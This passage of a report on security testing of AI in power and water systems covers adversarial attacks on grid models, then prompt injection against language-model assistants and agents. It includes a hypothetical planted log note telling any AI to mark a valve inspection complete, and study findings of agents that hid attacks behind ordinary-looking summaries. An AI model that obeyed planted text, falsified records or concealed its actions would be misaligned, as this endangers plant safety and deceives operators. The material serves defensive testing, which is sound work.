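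The difference comes from how the factory chooses its schedule, which is to minimise its predicted electricity bill. If an attack raises the predicted price by the same amount in every hour, the predicted bill rises by that amount multiplied by the total electricity used. In the simplest version of the simulated factory, the daily total is the same whatever the schedule, so every schedule's bill rises equally and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole day's predicted prices in this way, whereas the mirror attack changed which hours looked cheap.

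Larger changes did more damage. At 0.5 standard deviations, which the researchers think a person would notice, the mirror attack wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories. Demand response saved a simulated 90 MW aluminium plant €305,000 in the test month. The mirror attack cost the plant €16,800 at the hard-to-notice limit and €401,500 at 0.5 standard deviations, where the plant would have done better to run at a constant rate. In summer, a flexible factory still benefited from demand response under the largest attack, but in winter its savings fell to around zero. These losses are all financial, and the study did not examine whether the altered schedules would strain the grid.

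Chung and Zhang found a similar mismatch between the measure and the harm. They compared a quick, one-step attack on the voltage controller with a slower one that refined the false readings repeatedly. The quick attack lowered the controller's overall score more, but it caused only 3,000 voltage violations against 5,437 for the slower attack. The score also includes power losses and the cost of operating equipment, so a tester who cared about voltage limits and ranked the attacks by score would have chosen the wrong one. (Controllers that the researchers trained on attacked readings did much better, and the section on fixing weaknesses covers that remedy.)

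In the restoration experiment, the outcome depended heavily on how much forecast error the system could absorb. With eight weather entries altered, the forecast for the worst-affected section was 21 kilowatts too low at the first stage, and the equipment that balances the section covered the difference. At the second stage, when the simulation also limited how quickly that equipment could change its output, the error was 22 kilowatts in a load of 2,844, or 0.8%, and restoration failed.

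Utilities' forecasts for small areas are often off by more than 0.8% without any attack, a problem the experiment avoids by assuming an accurate forecaster. The restoration plan might well fail on an ordinary day, so the result is at least as much evidence that the plan is too sensitive to forecast errors as that the attack is powerful. A utility that relies on such a plan would still want to know about this weakness.

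In Ren and colleagues' attack on the line detector, the attacker intercepts the detector's past outputs, trains a substitute model to imitate them, and uses the substitute to design false measurements. Of the cases where the detector had originally found every sabotaged line, the false data made it miss at least one line in 74% on the 30-bus network and 46% on the 118-bus network. Random false data under the same limits did so in about 25% on both. As in the temperature example, coordinated changes did more harm than random ones, even though the attacker here had only an imperfect copy of the model.

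### What the results prove about a working grid

All four experiments ran in simulation, on models that the researchers had trained themselves. The results are good evidence that several types of grid model respond badly to small, coordinated changes, but much weaker evidence of how much harm an attack would do in a working grid, partly because of the size of the changes the experiments allowed.

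Chung and Zhang let the attacker falsify each reading by up to 10% of normal voltage. The controller's task is to keep voltages within 5% of normal, so a bus at normal voltage could appear to be at 90% or 110%, far enough outside that range that it should set off an alarm. They say they chose the 10% limit to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. The limit seems generous to the attacker, though the slower attack used the maximum change on only 44% of the readings.

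The other limits on how much an attack can change the data also have problems. Kortmann and Cramer set theirs by judging when a person looking at the data would notice something odd, and did not try an automatic check. Ren and colleagues allow changes of up to 25% in a measurement. They suggest that checking measurements against the physics of power flow could expose inconsistent false data, but did not test their attack against such a defence. Their simulation also uses a simplified, linear model of power flow.

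Some of the systems performed poorly before anyone attacked them. On the 118-bus network, Ren and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 30% of the undamaged lines it examined. It found every sabotaged line in only 408 of 1,000 cases, and in 258 of 1,000 on the smaller network. The 74% and 46% figures apply only to those cases. An operator might not rely on such a detector, and a better one could be harder or easier to fool. The voltage controller also allowed about one violation every two hours before it was attacked.

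The simulations also omit most of the people and systems that surround a model in use. Control-room staff may notice that a forecast looks wrong for a hot day, but none of the four studies included staff who could question the model's output. A second forecasting system may produce a different forecast. Automatic protection may disconnect equipment before it is damaged, which could contain the problem or cut off more customers.

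An operator should therefore use the methods from these papers without relying on the percentages they report. A utility that repeats the restoration test with its own forecaster, its usual forecasting errors and its actual reserves will learn whether an attack adds to the risk it already accepts.

### Whether attackers need the mathematics

Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that once attackers have gained access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. They add that attacks in academic papers often don't account for operational conditions and may fail outside the laboratory.

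Their examples are mostly familiar attack methods applied to machine-learning systems. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files could run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. In late 2022, an attacker published a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and it stole data from computers that installed it. Neither attack required computing a model's gradients, which some attacks use to find input changes that cause errors. Similarly, an intruder who controlled a utility's forecasting server could edit the model file or simply overwrite the forecast in the database.

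Some of a forecasting model's inputs come from outside the utility, so an attacker may be able to alter them without breaking into the control centre. Chao and colleagues target weather data because utilities often buy them from other companies and receive them over external connections, which makes them easier to intercept than the utility's own measurements. An attacker may also be able to query a forecasting service that runs in a supplier's cloud.

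This is persuasive for weather feeds but less so for the other experiments. To reproduce Chung and Zhang's attack, someone would need a full copy of the controller and the ability to falsify voltage readings across the network. An intruder with that much access could probably send commands directly. Ren and colleagues' attacker needs no queries, but can already disconnect power lines and block measurements. The false data would hide the damage and delay repairs, which is a secondary benefit to the attacker.

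An attacker with access to an outside feed doesn't always need a mathematical search, either. In the 24-temperature example, the best attack is to lower every hourly temperature by half a degree, which anyone who knows that heat raises demand could guess. A search is most useful to an attacker who must change very few values or avoid notice. In Chao and colleagues' worst-affected section, changing four carefully chosen weather entries left 81% of the load unrestored, almost as much as the 86% left by a standard attack that changed 72 entries.

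Smith and Ingram are probably right about what most intruders would try first. An operator that can afford only one test should check who can change the model file, the forecast database and the incoming data, rather than pay someone to calculate gradients. But calculating gradients is useful even if no attacker ever does it, because it shows how large an undetected error the rest of the system can survive, whether the error comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor. Neither side gives counts of real attacks on grid models, so nobody can say how often either kind of attack occurs.

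### Mjölnir and Lantern

Many utilities lack the staff to run such tests themselves. In April 2026 the US government announced a shared testing facility, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed with the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers can upload a model that supports energy operations, planning or grid management and run a range of attacks on it.

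The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something else fails or an attacker compromises it. Mjölnir also allows direct comparisons, so a utility choosing between two load forecasters could see which one resists attack better and by how much, instead of having to rely on the vendors' claims.

Comparing models is not enough to determine whether an attack would violate an operational objective. An attack on the more robust of two forecasting models could still cause a shortage at a utility with little reserve, while the less robust model might be safe at another utility. The Department of Energy promises information about the effects of attacks on energy applications, but its announcement does not explain how the testbed represents the equipment and schedules around a model.

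No test results from the Mjölnir testbed appear to be public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which attacks it runs, how many utilities have used it or how typical models perform. It is also unclear whether a model that does well in its tests would withstand an adaptive attack, one that takes the model's defences into account. Utilities may have good reasons to keep their own results private, but anonymous totals would answer some of these questions. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a second testbed, Stormbreaker, which extends the work to language models and agents. That July announcement gives no results either.

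Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another of the department's laboratories, has taken a different approach with a tool called Lantern. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025), in *Lantern*, observe that academic studies usually attack thousands of examples and report the percentage that succeed. A real attacker often needs only one success and can spend time perfecting it. Lantern therefore lets a user choose a single example, restrict which parts of it the attack can change, adjust the attack and see the result immediately. It builds on an open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks.

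The same applies to load forecasting. An attack that makes little difference on an average day may cause a shortage on an evening when a power station has failed, and an attacker can wait for such an evening. Testers should look for the worst days as well as the worst inputs, because averaging the effect over a year would hide those days.

Human assessment of an AI model takes months, while an organisation may want to deploy the model within a month, says Edmon Begoli, who directs Oak Ridge's AI security centre, in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. The laboratory has since developed Photon, which uses supercomputers to search AI models for vulnerabilities quickly, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. A utility could use bulk testing to find suspicious cases and then examine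 the worst by hand.

Both of Lantern's published examples use images. In one, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the bumper. In the other, the user attacks a face-recognition model and can see at a glance when the altered photograph looks suspicious. Few people could spot a suspicious list of 24 temperatures as easily, so a utility that adopted the tool would first need its own rule for which changes to the weather data are believable.

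## Testing language-model assistants and agents

A load forecaster accepts only numbers, so a tester can limit how far an input may change, for example to half a degree of temperature, and search for the most damaging change within that limit. A language-model assistant accepts any text, and one added sentence can change its whole answer, so there is no comparably useful limit on the size of a change. Testers instead limit where the attacker can write, and count how often planted text changes what the system does.

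### How data becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text. In a utility's assistant, that sequence might contain the developer's rules, an engineer's question, pages from a pump manual and last week's maintenance log. The model calculates a likely continuation from the whole sequence. Developers train models to follow instructions, and this training affects how a model responds to a sentence in the log as well as to the engineer's question.

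Database software avoids a similar problem by separating commands from data. A program can send the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to give trusted instructions more weight, but the model's response to the markers is also learned and sometimes fails. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which surveys failures and remedies in agents, concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general.

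Industrial documents make the distinction especially hard, because manuals and logs are full of legitimate instructions, such as to close the inlet valve before opening the pump. An assistant that ignored them all would be useless. The model has to infer from context which instructions are part of its task, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to be.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker leaves it in a document, email or web page that the system reads later, and may never interact with the system. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that text injected into an agent can affect which tool the model selects and what values it supplies, as well as what it writes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program with legitimate authority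 misuses it on someone else's behalf. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has access.

### From answering to acting

Suppose a water utility's assistant reads a maintenance log that outside contractors can edit. Someone uses a contractor's account to add a note instructing any AI system to treat a relief valve's overdue inspection as complete. The consequences depend on what the assistant can do.

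| System | Immediate effect of the note | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers questions | It tells an engineer that the inspection is complete | The engineer believes it, and the valve later fails to open under high pressure |
| Drafts changes for approval | It prepares an order that closes the inspection | A busy supervisor approves the order, and the official record now misleads everyone who checks it |
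| Acts through tools | It closes the inspection itself | It falsifies records for many valves before anyone looks; if it can also reach control equipment, it could change pressure settings |

When a system only answers questions, someone still has to act on the answer and may check it first. A draft is easier to accept, because the supervisor can approve it with one click and may never see the log entry it was based on. An agent can cause any harm its permissions allow, unless another safeguard stops it.

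Testers should determine a product's type from its list of tools, because its label is a poor guide. For example, an assistant described as only answering questions may be able to send information out of the company if it can fetch web pages, by including that information in the addresses it requests.

An agent's account of its work may also hide an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants tried to make agents take harmful actions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. In one example, an email assistant marked a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and then gave the user an ordinary-looking summary. Asking control-room staff to read an agent's summaries is therefore weak protection against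 such attacks.

### A test plan

The tester first lists every source of text the system reads and who can write to each one. These sources can include manuals, suppliers' notices, incident tickets, free-text fields in alarms, and the outputs of other tools. The tester then lists every tool the system can call and the account it uses. Each combination of a source and a tool is a possible attack path, so six sources and four tools give 24 paths to test.

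For each path, the tester plants a harmless marker instruction in a copy of the source. It might tell the assistant to include a meaningless code word in its answer, or tell an agent to call a dummy tool unrelated to the task. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, use unrelated tool calls for this purpose. In their example, an agent booking a tutoring session reads injected text and records someone's vital signs in a health tracker. They argue that harmless goals give a cleaner measurement, because a model may refuse an obviously dangerous instruction only because it recognises the danger, and still follow other instructions it finds in a document.

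A marker test can also overstate the danger. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BrowseSafe++* that attacks on web-browsing agents succeeded less often when they aimed to change something than when they aimed only to alter an answer. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, a successful marker test shows behavioural susceptibility. To confirm a penetration, the tester has to show that the same path can violate an operational objective, for example by marking a safety inspection as closed in a test copy of the maintenance system.

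Scoring also needs care. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, searched outputs for telltale text. In one trial, the model noticed an attempt to extract a confidential reference number and warned the reader, but it quoted the number in the warning and so leaked it. When an attack only tries to elicit a meaningless code word, however, a simple text search would count a correct warning that quotes the word as a successful attack. Testers should therefore read a sample of the outputs and, for agents, check the log of tool calls.

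The tester then runs the system without an attack for comparison and repeats each attack many times, as in tests of grid models. The results should include the success rate per attempt and per campaign. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker at the same goal, and it succeeds if any attempt does.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

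1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who can add notes to a maintenance log can probably make 100 attempts, unless somebody notices the first few.

The same formula shows that a short test proves little. If a tester makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be close to 3%, since a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. An attacker who made 100 attempts on such a system would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

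### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, which can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own restrictions. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, designed for each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

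The study assumes attackers have plenty of computing power, more than someone targeting a small water utility is likely to have. However, skilled people did at least as well as the automated methods. Automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected subset of tests, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

Models have since improved. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the competition has become a recurring event, with four rounds between April and August 2026. Kurakin and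 colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time when testers replay attacks from the competition.

Three studies from autumn 2026 with stronger attackers show that developers are not close to solving the problem. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained one language model to attack others. Earlier methods of this kind scored 0% against the strong models tested, because the attacking model never succeeded in training and so had nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on a weaker target first, then on harder ones that it could already beat occasionally. Chen and colleagues took injections that had appeared on real websites and revised them after each failure. Kurakin and colleagues used teams of AI agents that shared notes on what worked.

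| Evaluation | Target | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models | Competition participants | 0.5% per attempt; at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | Trained attacking model | 18.3% per attempt; 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Several web-browsing agents | Real injections, replayed and then revised | 0.5% to 4% of tasks when replayed; 31% to 95% within 64 attempts |
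| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | The strongest of five automated attackers | 13% of scenarios |

The rows can't be used to rank the models because the tasks and rules differ. They do show that attackers can succeed in many scenarios even when few individual attempts work. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers eventually succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

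The formula for independent attempts can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. At 18.3% per attempt, it predicts success within ten attempts in 87% of cases, but Yin and colleagues observed 45%. The likely reason is that attacks succeed almost every time on some test cases and hardly ever on others, so repeated attempts at a resistant case achieve little. The results from Chen and colleagues show that the formula can also underestimate success, because an attacker who learns from failures can do far better than the first attempt would suggest. Testers should therefore run whole attack campaigns and use the formula only for a rough first estimate.

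Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models, so a finished product may resist attacks better. But every model they tested became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to attackers about as capable as those in the test, and it will become outdated as attackers gain access to better models.

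Operators may struggle to repeat these tests after a model update, because most researchers keep their attacking models or code private to prevent misuse. They can at least ask the supplier what kind of attacker it tested against, how many attempts the attacker had, and when it ran the tests.

### Two studies in industrial settings

The evaluations above used offices, shops, websites and software projects. Only two public studies appear to have measured attacks of this kind on language models in energy, water or industrial control, and neither used a real plant.

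Watson and colleagues, at Purdue University, tested injection attacks on language models handling six kinds of industrial paperwork. One was predictive maintenance, in which a model writes work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Across 3,000 trials with five models, 65.1% of the injections succeeded overall, and 64.0% succeeded in predictive maintenance. Attacks that told the model to replace a true fact with a false one worked best, succeeding in 97% of the maintenance trials. The researchers suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary correction. Attempts to make the model leave something out of a work order succeeded in only 27% of trials.

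The headline figure depends heavily on which models were tested. Three small models that anyone can download failed in 84% to 90% of trials, and GPT-4o, from 2024, failed in 56%. A Claude Sonnet model, for which the paper gives two different version numbers, failed in 11%, though it still accepted 45% of the false facts. Half of the trials also added the attack directly to the prompt. When the attack was inside a document, as it would be in a tampered log, the overall failure rate was 57%. All the documents were synthetic, and the study did not check whether the work orders were correct without an attack.

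The results for small models still matter to operators, because a plant that wants to keep its data on site may choose a model it can run itself. Kurakin and colleagues also found remarkably low resistance in three recent downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five agents, all using the same language model, played the crew, including a senior operator and a safety adviser. An attacker could send up to ten messages per session, posing for example as a regulator, a manager or a supplier. Many of these messages are more like fraud than hidden instructions, but both exploit the difficulty of deciding which text has authority. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost any of six critical safety functions, for example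 after a series of bad control actions.

The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions succeeded, depending on the model. The models failed in different sessions. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Because the overall success rates are nearly the same, an operator choosing between the models would need to know which kinds of attack each one resists.

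In separate runs, the effect of a safeguard depended on the model used. With all ten guardrails already in place, adding the safety adviser cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude-based adviser approved many of the false requests that the GPT-based one vetoed. Each figure comes from 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest differences. Even so, the result is a good reason to test safeguards with the model an operator will use, and to retest them if the supplier changes the model.

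The plant in this study is an abstract text simulation without realistic reactor physics, and a simple program stands in for the person who approves high-impact actions. The four models are fairly small. The recorded attacks did not adapt to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. Some sessions begin with an accident already under way, so an operator repeating the test should also run the same accident without an attacker to learn how often the crew would lose control anyway.

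*PLCBench* (2026) examines whether attacking agents can cause lasting physical effects once they have access to industrial controllers, and *CritBench* (2026) tests five models on 81 cybersecurity tasks in digital substations. Neither measures whether planted text can redirect an operator's own assistant. The grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, in which a compromised document leads to an unsafe switching action, remains hypothetical. No public study appears to have tested it, even in simulation, and there seems to be no such work at all on water systems.

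### The case for bounded use

CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because a model can produce plausible but false information. They treat this as a reliability problem and prompt injection as a separate security risk, so their conclusion would still hold if someone found a complete defence against injection.

The same agencies see value in language models for routine tasks, maintenance scheduling and support for human decisions. Power engineers are considering similar uses. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) includes operator support from generative AI among its methods for securing the grid. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, does not rule out using such advice, but its conditions for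 any deployment include a safety review of the particular site, validated procedures and approval by someone accountable.

Bounded use is easiest to justify when a person can easily check the output. An engineer responding to a pump alarm at night may need one page out of several thousand. An assistant that finds the page and displays the original saves time, and the engineer will probably notice if it's the wrong page. An injected instruction could still make the assistant hide the right page, but could not make it operate the pump. The test results give no reason to forbid this use, but they are a much better argument against letting an agent that reads contractors' notes change equipment settings.

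Maintenance scheduling is harder to classify. The agencies list it among the benefits of language models, but postponing a relief valve inspection is a safety decision, even if the software records it as a calendar entry. Operators that follow the guidance will have to decide which scheduling changes affect safety, and it is better to judge this by the worst outcome a wrong entry could cause than by the name of the program that makes the entry.

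## Deciding which weaknesses to deal with first

Testing can find more weaknesses than an operator can deal with at once, so somebody has to decide which to deal with first. Some equipment can be changed only during a planned shutdown, and the few people who understand a forecasting model are usually busy running it.

A hypothetical utility has found two weaknesses. Flaw A is a coding error in an analytics server that is isolated from the control network. The security team expects a 5% chance each year of an attack that does $200,000 of damage. Flaw B is an evasion weakness in the load forecaster. Someone who alters the weather feed on a critical evening could cause a power shortage costing $20 million, but the team can only guess that the yearly probability is between 0.05% and 2%. The figures are invented, but the lack of a good estimate for flaw B is realistic.

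### What a severity score measures

A CVSS base score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm could follow, but it describes the flaw in general rather than in a particular company's network. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) notes that base scores need to be reassessed for each product and configuration. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that the score also leaves out local defences and whether anyone is currently exploiting the flaw.

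Flaw A scores 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 if anyone on the server's network can use it to take complete control without a password. The server's isolation doesn't affect the base score.

Flaw B is harder to score. Even if we assume that the attacker works over a network, needs no privileges on the forecaster and does not depend on a user's mistake, the scorer must still decide whether altering the feed is a simple or a complex attack, and whether a forecast that is 2% too low is slight or serious harm to integrity. The four combinations give scores of 3.7, 5.3, 5.9 and 7.5. None of these scores depends on how much generation the utility has in reserve, which determines whether the error is harmless or causes a shortage.

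Users can adjust CVSS scores for their own environment. If the utility records that only machines on the same local network can reach the server, flaw A's score falls to 8.8. If it also records that the integrity of the forecast is highly important, flaw B's range becomes 4.4 to 9.3. Either flaw can now rank first, depending on two judgements that competent analysts could make differently.

Even an adjusted CVSS score doesn't estimate how often attacks will happen. For ordinary flaws with a CVE identifier, security teams can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will soon exploit them. Flaw B probably wouldn't have an identifier, so it would get no estimate.

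### Scores designed for AI

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other established methods to 56 attacks on language models, including prompt injection and model theft. The scores barely varied between types of attack, so they would be little help in deciding which to deal with first. Three language models produced the assessments and people checked them, so some of the uniformity may come from the assessors.

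Another difficulty is that AI weaknesses change. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring system, cites research arguing that CVSS suits AI platforms poorly because their vulnerabilities can change as the data drift. A coding error generally stays the same until someone edits the program, but Flaw B could become more or less serious each time the utility retrains the forecaster.

The most developed attempt to score vulnerabilities in language-model agents is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. AIVSS, which was at draft version 0.8 in March 2026, starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score. The organisation using it then rates ten features that can make an agent more dangerous, and adjusts the result for the level of threat and for existing safeguards. Spektion, a security company, observes that the organisation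 does the AI-specific part of the calculation itself, so the result reflects its circumstances better than a published score can.

According to Spektion, AIVSS depends on a published CVE with a CVSS score, which many AI weaknesses lack. An operator could calculate a starting score itself, but it would face the same choices as with flaw B. The ten ratings are also ordinal, meaning they rank cases without measuring the distance between them, so adding them together can give a false impression of precision. OWASP's draft includes a caveat about this.

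General rankings can mislead an infrastructure operator too. OWASP ranks ten core risks of agents by severity, as judged by experts. Insecure interaction with critical systems comes seventh, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. A water utility whose agent reads contractors' notes and can change pressure settings would have good reason to put both near the top.

### Starting from the physical consequence

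An operator can begin with the outcomes it must prevent and work backwards. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends this for national policy. Officials would identify the sectors that depend on AI, then the functions that AI supports, then which of those functions would be unacceptable to disrupt, and finally the hardware and software behind them. MITRE wants them to define unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a function.

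The US government did something similar for ordinary computing after a 2013 executive order, when it listed organisations where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects. MITRE considers the list a useful way to focus attention, but says naming companies did not show where in their systems to add protection.

A single utility can apply the same reasoning. It might decide that an unplanned blackout affecting more than 10,000 customers is unacceptable, then trace which models could contribute to one. The forecaster could, because its output determines how much generation is ready, but the isolated analytics server could not. The utility would therefore deal with flaw B first, without having to estimate how likely an attack is.

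The method needs an accurate inventory, a model of the physical system and knowledge of what happens when safeguards fail. It also needs a boundary that sets whose losses are counted. Thapa and colleagues point out that when several organisations depend on the same model or supplier, one compromise can affect all of them. A utility that counts only its own losses will underestimate how serious such a weakness is.

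Ranking by consequence is the best first filter for a plant, because it takes off the urgent list any weakness that cannot cause serious physical harm, whatever its severity score. It is much less useful for ordering the weaknesses that remain. A large operator may have dozens that could contribute to a blackout, some of them only after an extraordinary series of accidents. To choose between them, the operator also needs some estimate of how likely each one is to cause harm.

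### Two flaws and one unknown probability

The usual way to combine probability and damage is to multiply them:

expected yearly loss = yearly probability of a damaging attack × damage

For flaw A, this gives 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. For flaw B, it gives 0.0005 × $20 million = $10,000 at the low end and 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000 at the high end. Flaw B's average loss is therefore between 1 and 40 times flaw A's, depending on a probability that nobody has measured. The low end of 0.05% is also a guess. If the true figure were 0.01%, flaw B would cost an average of $2,000 a year and flaw A would come first.

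The uncertainty matters more when the cost of dealing with each flaw is included. Suppose a patch for flaw A costs $2,000 and removes the risk, for a net gain of $8,000 in the first year. For flaw B, a second weather feed and staff to compare it with the original would cost $50,000 a year and halve the expected loss. The net result would be between a loss of $45,000 and a gain of $150,000 a year. The second feed would produce a larger net gain than the patch in the first year only if the yearly probability of the attack exceeds about 0.58%, which is well inside the team's range.

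| Method | What it needs | Which flaw comes first |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Ease of attack; harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | A, at 9.8 against 7.5 or less |
| CVSS adjusted for the utility | The same, plus local access and the importance of each system | Either, at 8.8 against 4.4 to 9.3 |
| AIVSS | A CVSS version 4.0 score; ten ratings of an agent; threat and safeguards | Neither, since it is for agents |
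| Physical consequence | Critical functions; an unacceptable outcome; the systems that could cause it | B |
| Expected loss | Damage; yearly probability | B, if its probability exceeds 0.05% |
| Net gain from treatment | The same, plus the cost and effect of each remedy | B, if its probability exceeds about 0.58% |

In practice, the utility should probably install the cheap patch anyway and focus its discussion on the weather feed. Expected loss is also the same for one loss of $20 million as for a hundred losses of $200,000. A small utility might survive the hundred losses, spread over many years, but not the single large one, which is a reason to give flaw B extra weight even if its average cost is low.

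Breaking the unknown probability into parts shows where the uncertainty lies. The following guesses produce the team's range:

| What has to happen | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains the ability to alter the weather feed during the year | 10% | 20% |
| Having gained it, they try to distort the forecast | 5% | 20% |
| The attempt passes the utility's checks and causes a shortage | 10% | 50% |
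| All three | 0.05% | 2% |

The utility can use its suppliers' security records and ordinary data on intrusions to estimate the chance of someone gaining access. To estimate the chance of a shortage, it can attack a copy of the forecaster and compare the resulting errors with the reserves it held in the past, especially on the evenings when they were lowest. It also needs to know how likely an intruder would be to choose this attack over stealing data or demanding a ransom, which no test of the model can show.

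### Why recorded attacks do not give a rate

Public records offer limited help in deciding which weaknesses to deal with first. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing databases. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. The AI Incident Database, a larger collection of harms involving AI, had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but these include accidents and wrongful arrests as well as attacks, and contributors record details such as sector and attacker intent inconsistently.

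Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI, of which 53.6% targeted the model and 35.2% the data. These percentages cover only recorded attacks, and they can't be used to estimate what share of models were attacked, because the number of models in use is unknown.

If a utility's yearly probability of a successful attack were 2%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 150 years of operation, for example at 150 similar utilities over one year. A clean record of that size would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the 2% estimate. Equally strong evidence against an estimate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 years of operation without a successful attack. Both calculations assume that utilities would notice and report any successful attack, and that attackers' behaviour stays constant.

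### What governments found when they tried

In October 2023, a US executive order gave the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. In April 2024, the Energy Department published a summary of its interim assessment, *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*. It divided the risks into unintentional failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the AI supply chain. These categories are a reasonable way to organise the problem, but an operator with a limited budget needs to know how large each risk is to decide which flaw to fix first.

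The Energy Department was not unusual. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked 17 assessments from nine agencies against six basic steps. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 identified ways to reduce risk. Only one estimated how likely any harmful event was, and none measured the level of risk, which combines likelihood and harm. Ten did not link their proposed remedies to particular risks. GAO did not reveal which findings applied to which sector, but because none of the 17 measured the level of risk, the energy assessment did not either.

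The agencies blamed the deadline, how fast AI was changing and a lack of data. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also given them a template that omitted likelihood and the level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS correct its guidance quickly, and DHS agreed.

DHS fixed part of the problem in August 2024, when it asked agencies, in a revised template, to match remedies to specific uses of AI and to express some aspects of risk as percentages or rankings. The template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and DHS promised further guidance by the end of March 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy, which had paused the work.

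A better template would help because agencies would at least have to write down a range and defend it, but it would not supply the missing data. CISA officials told GAO that historical data on AI in these sectors was limited and might remain so. If it does, estimates of likelihood will mostly be expert opinion.

### What expert judgement can supply

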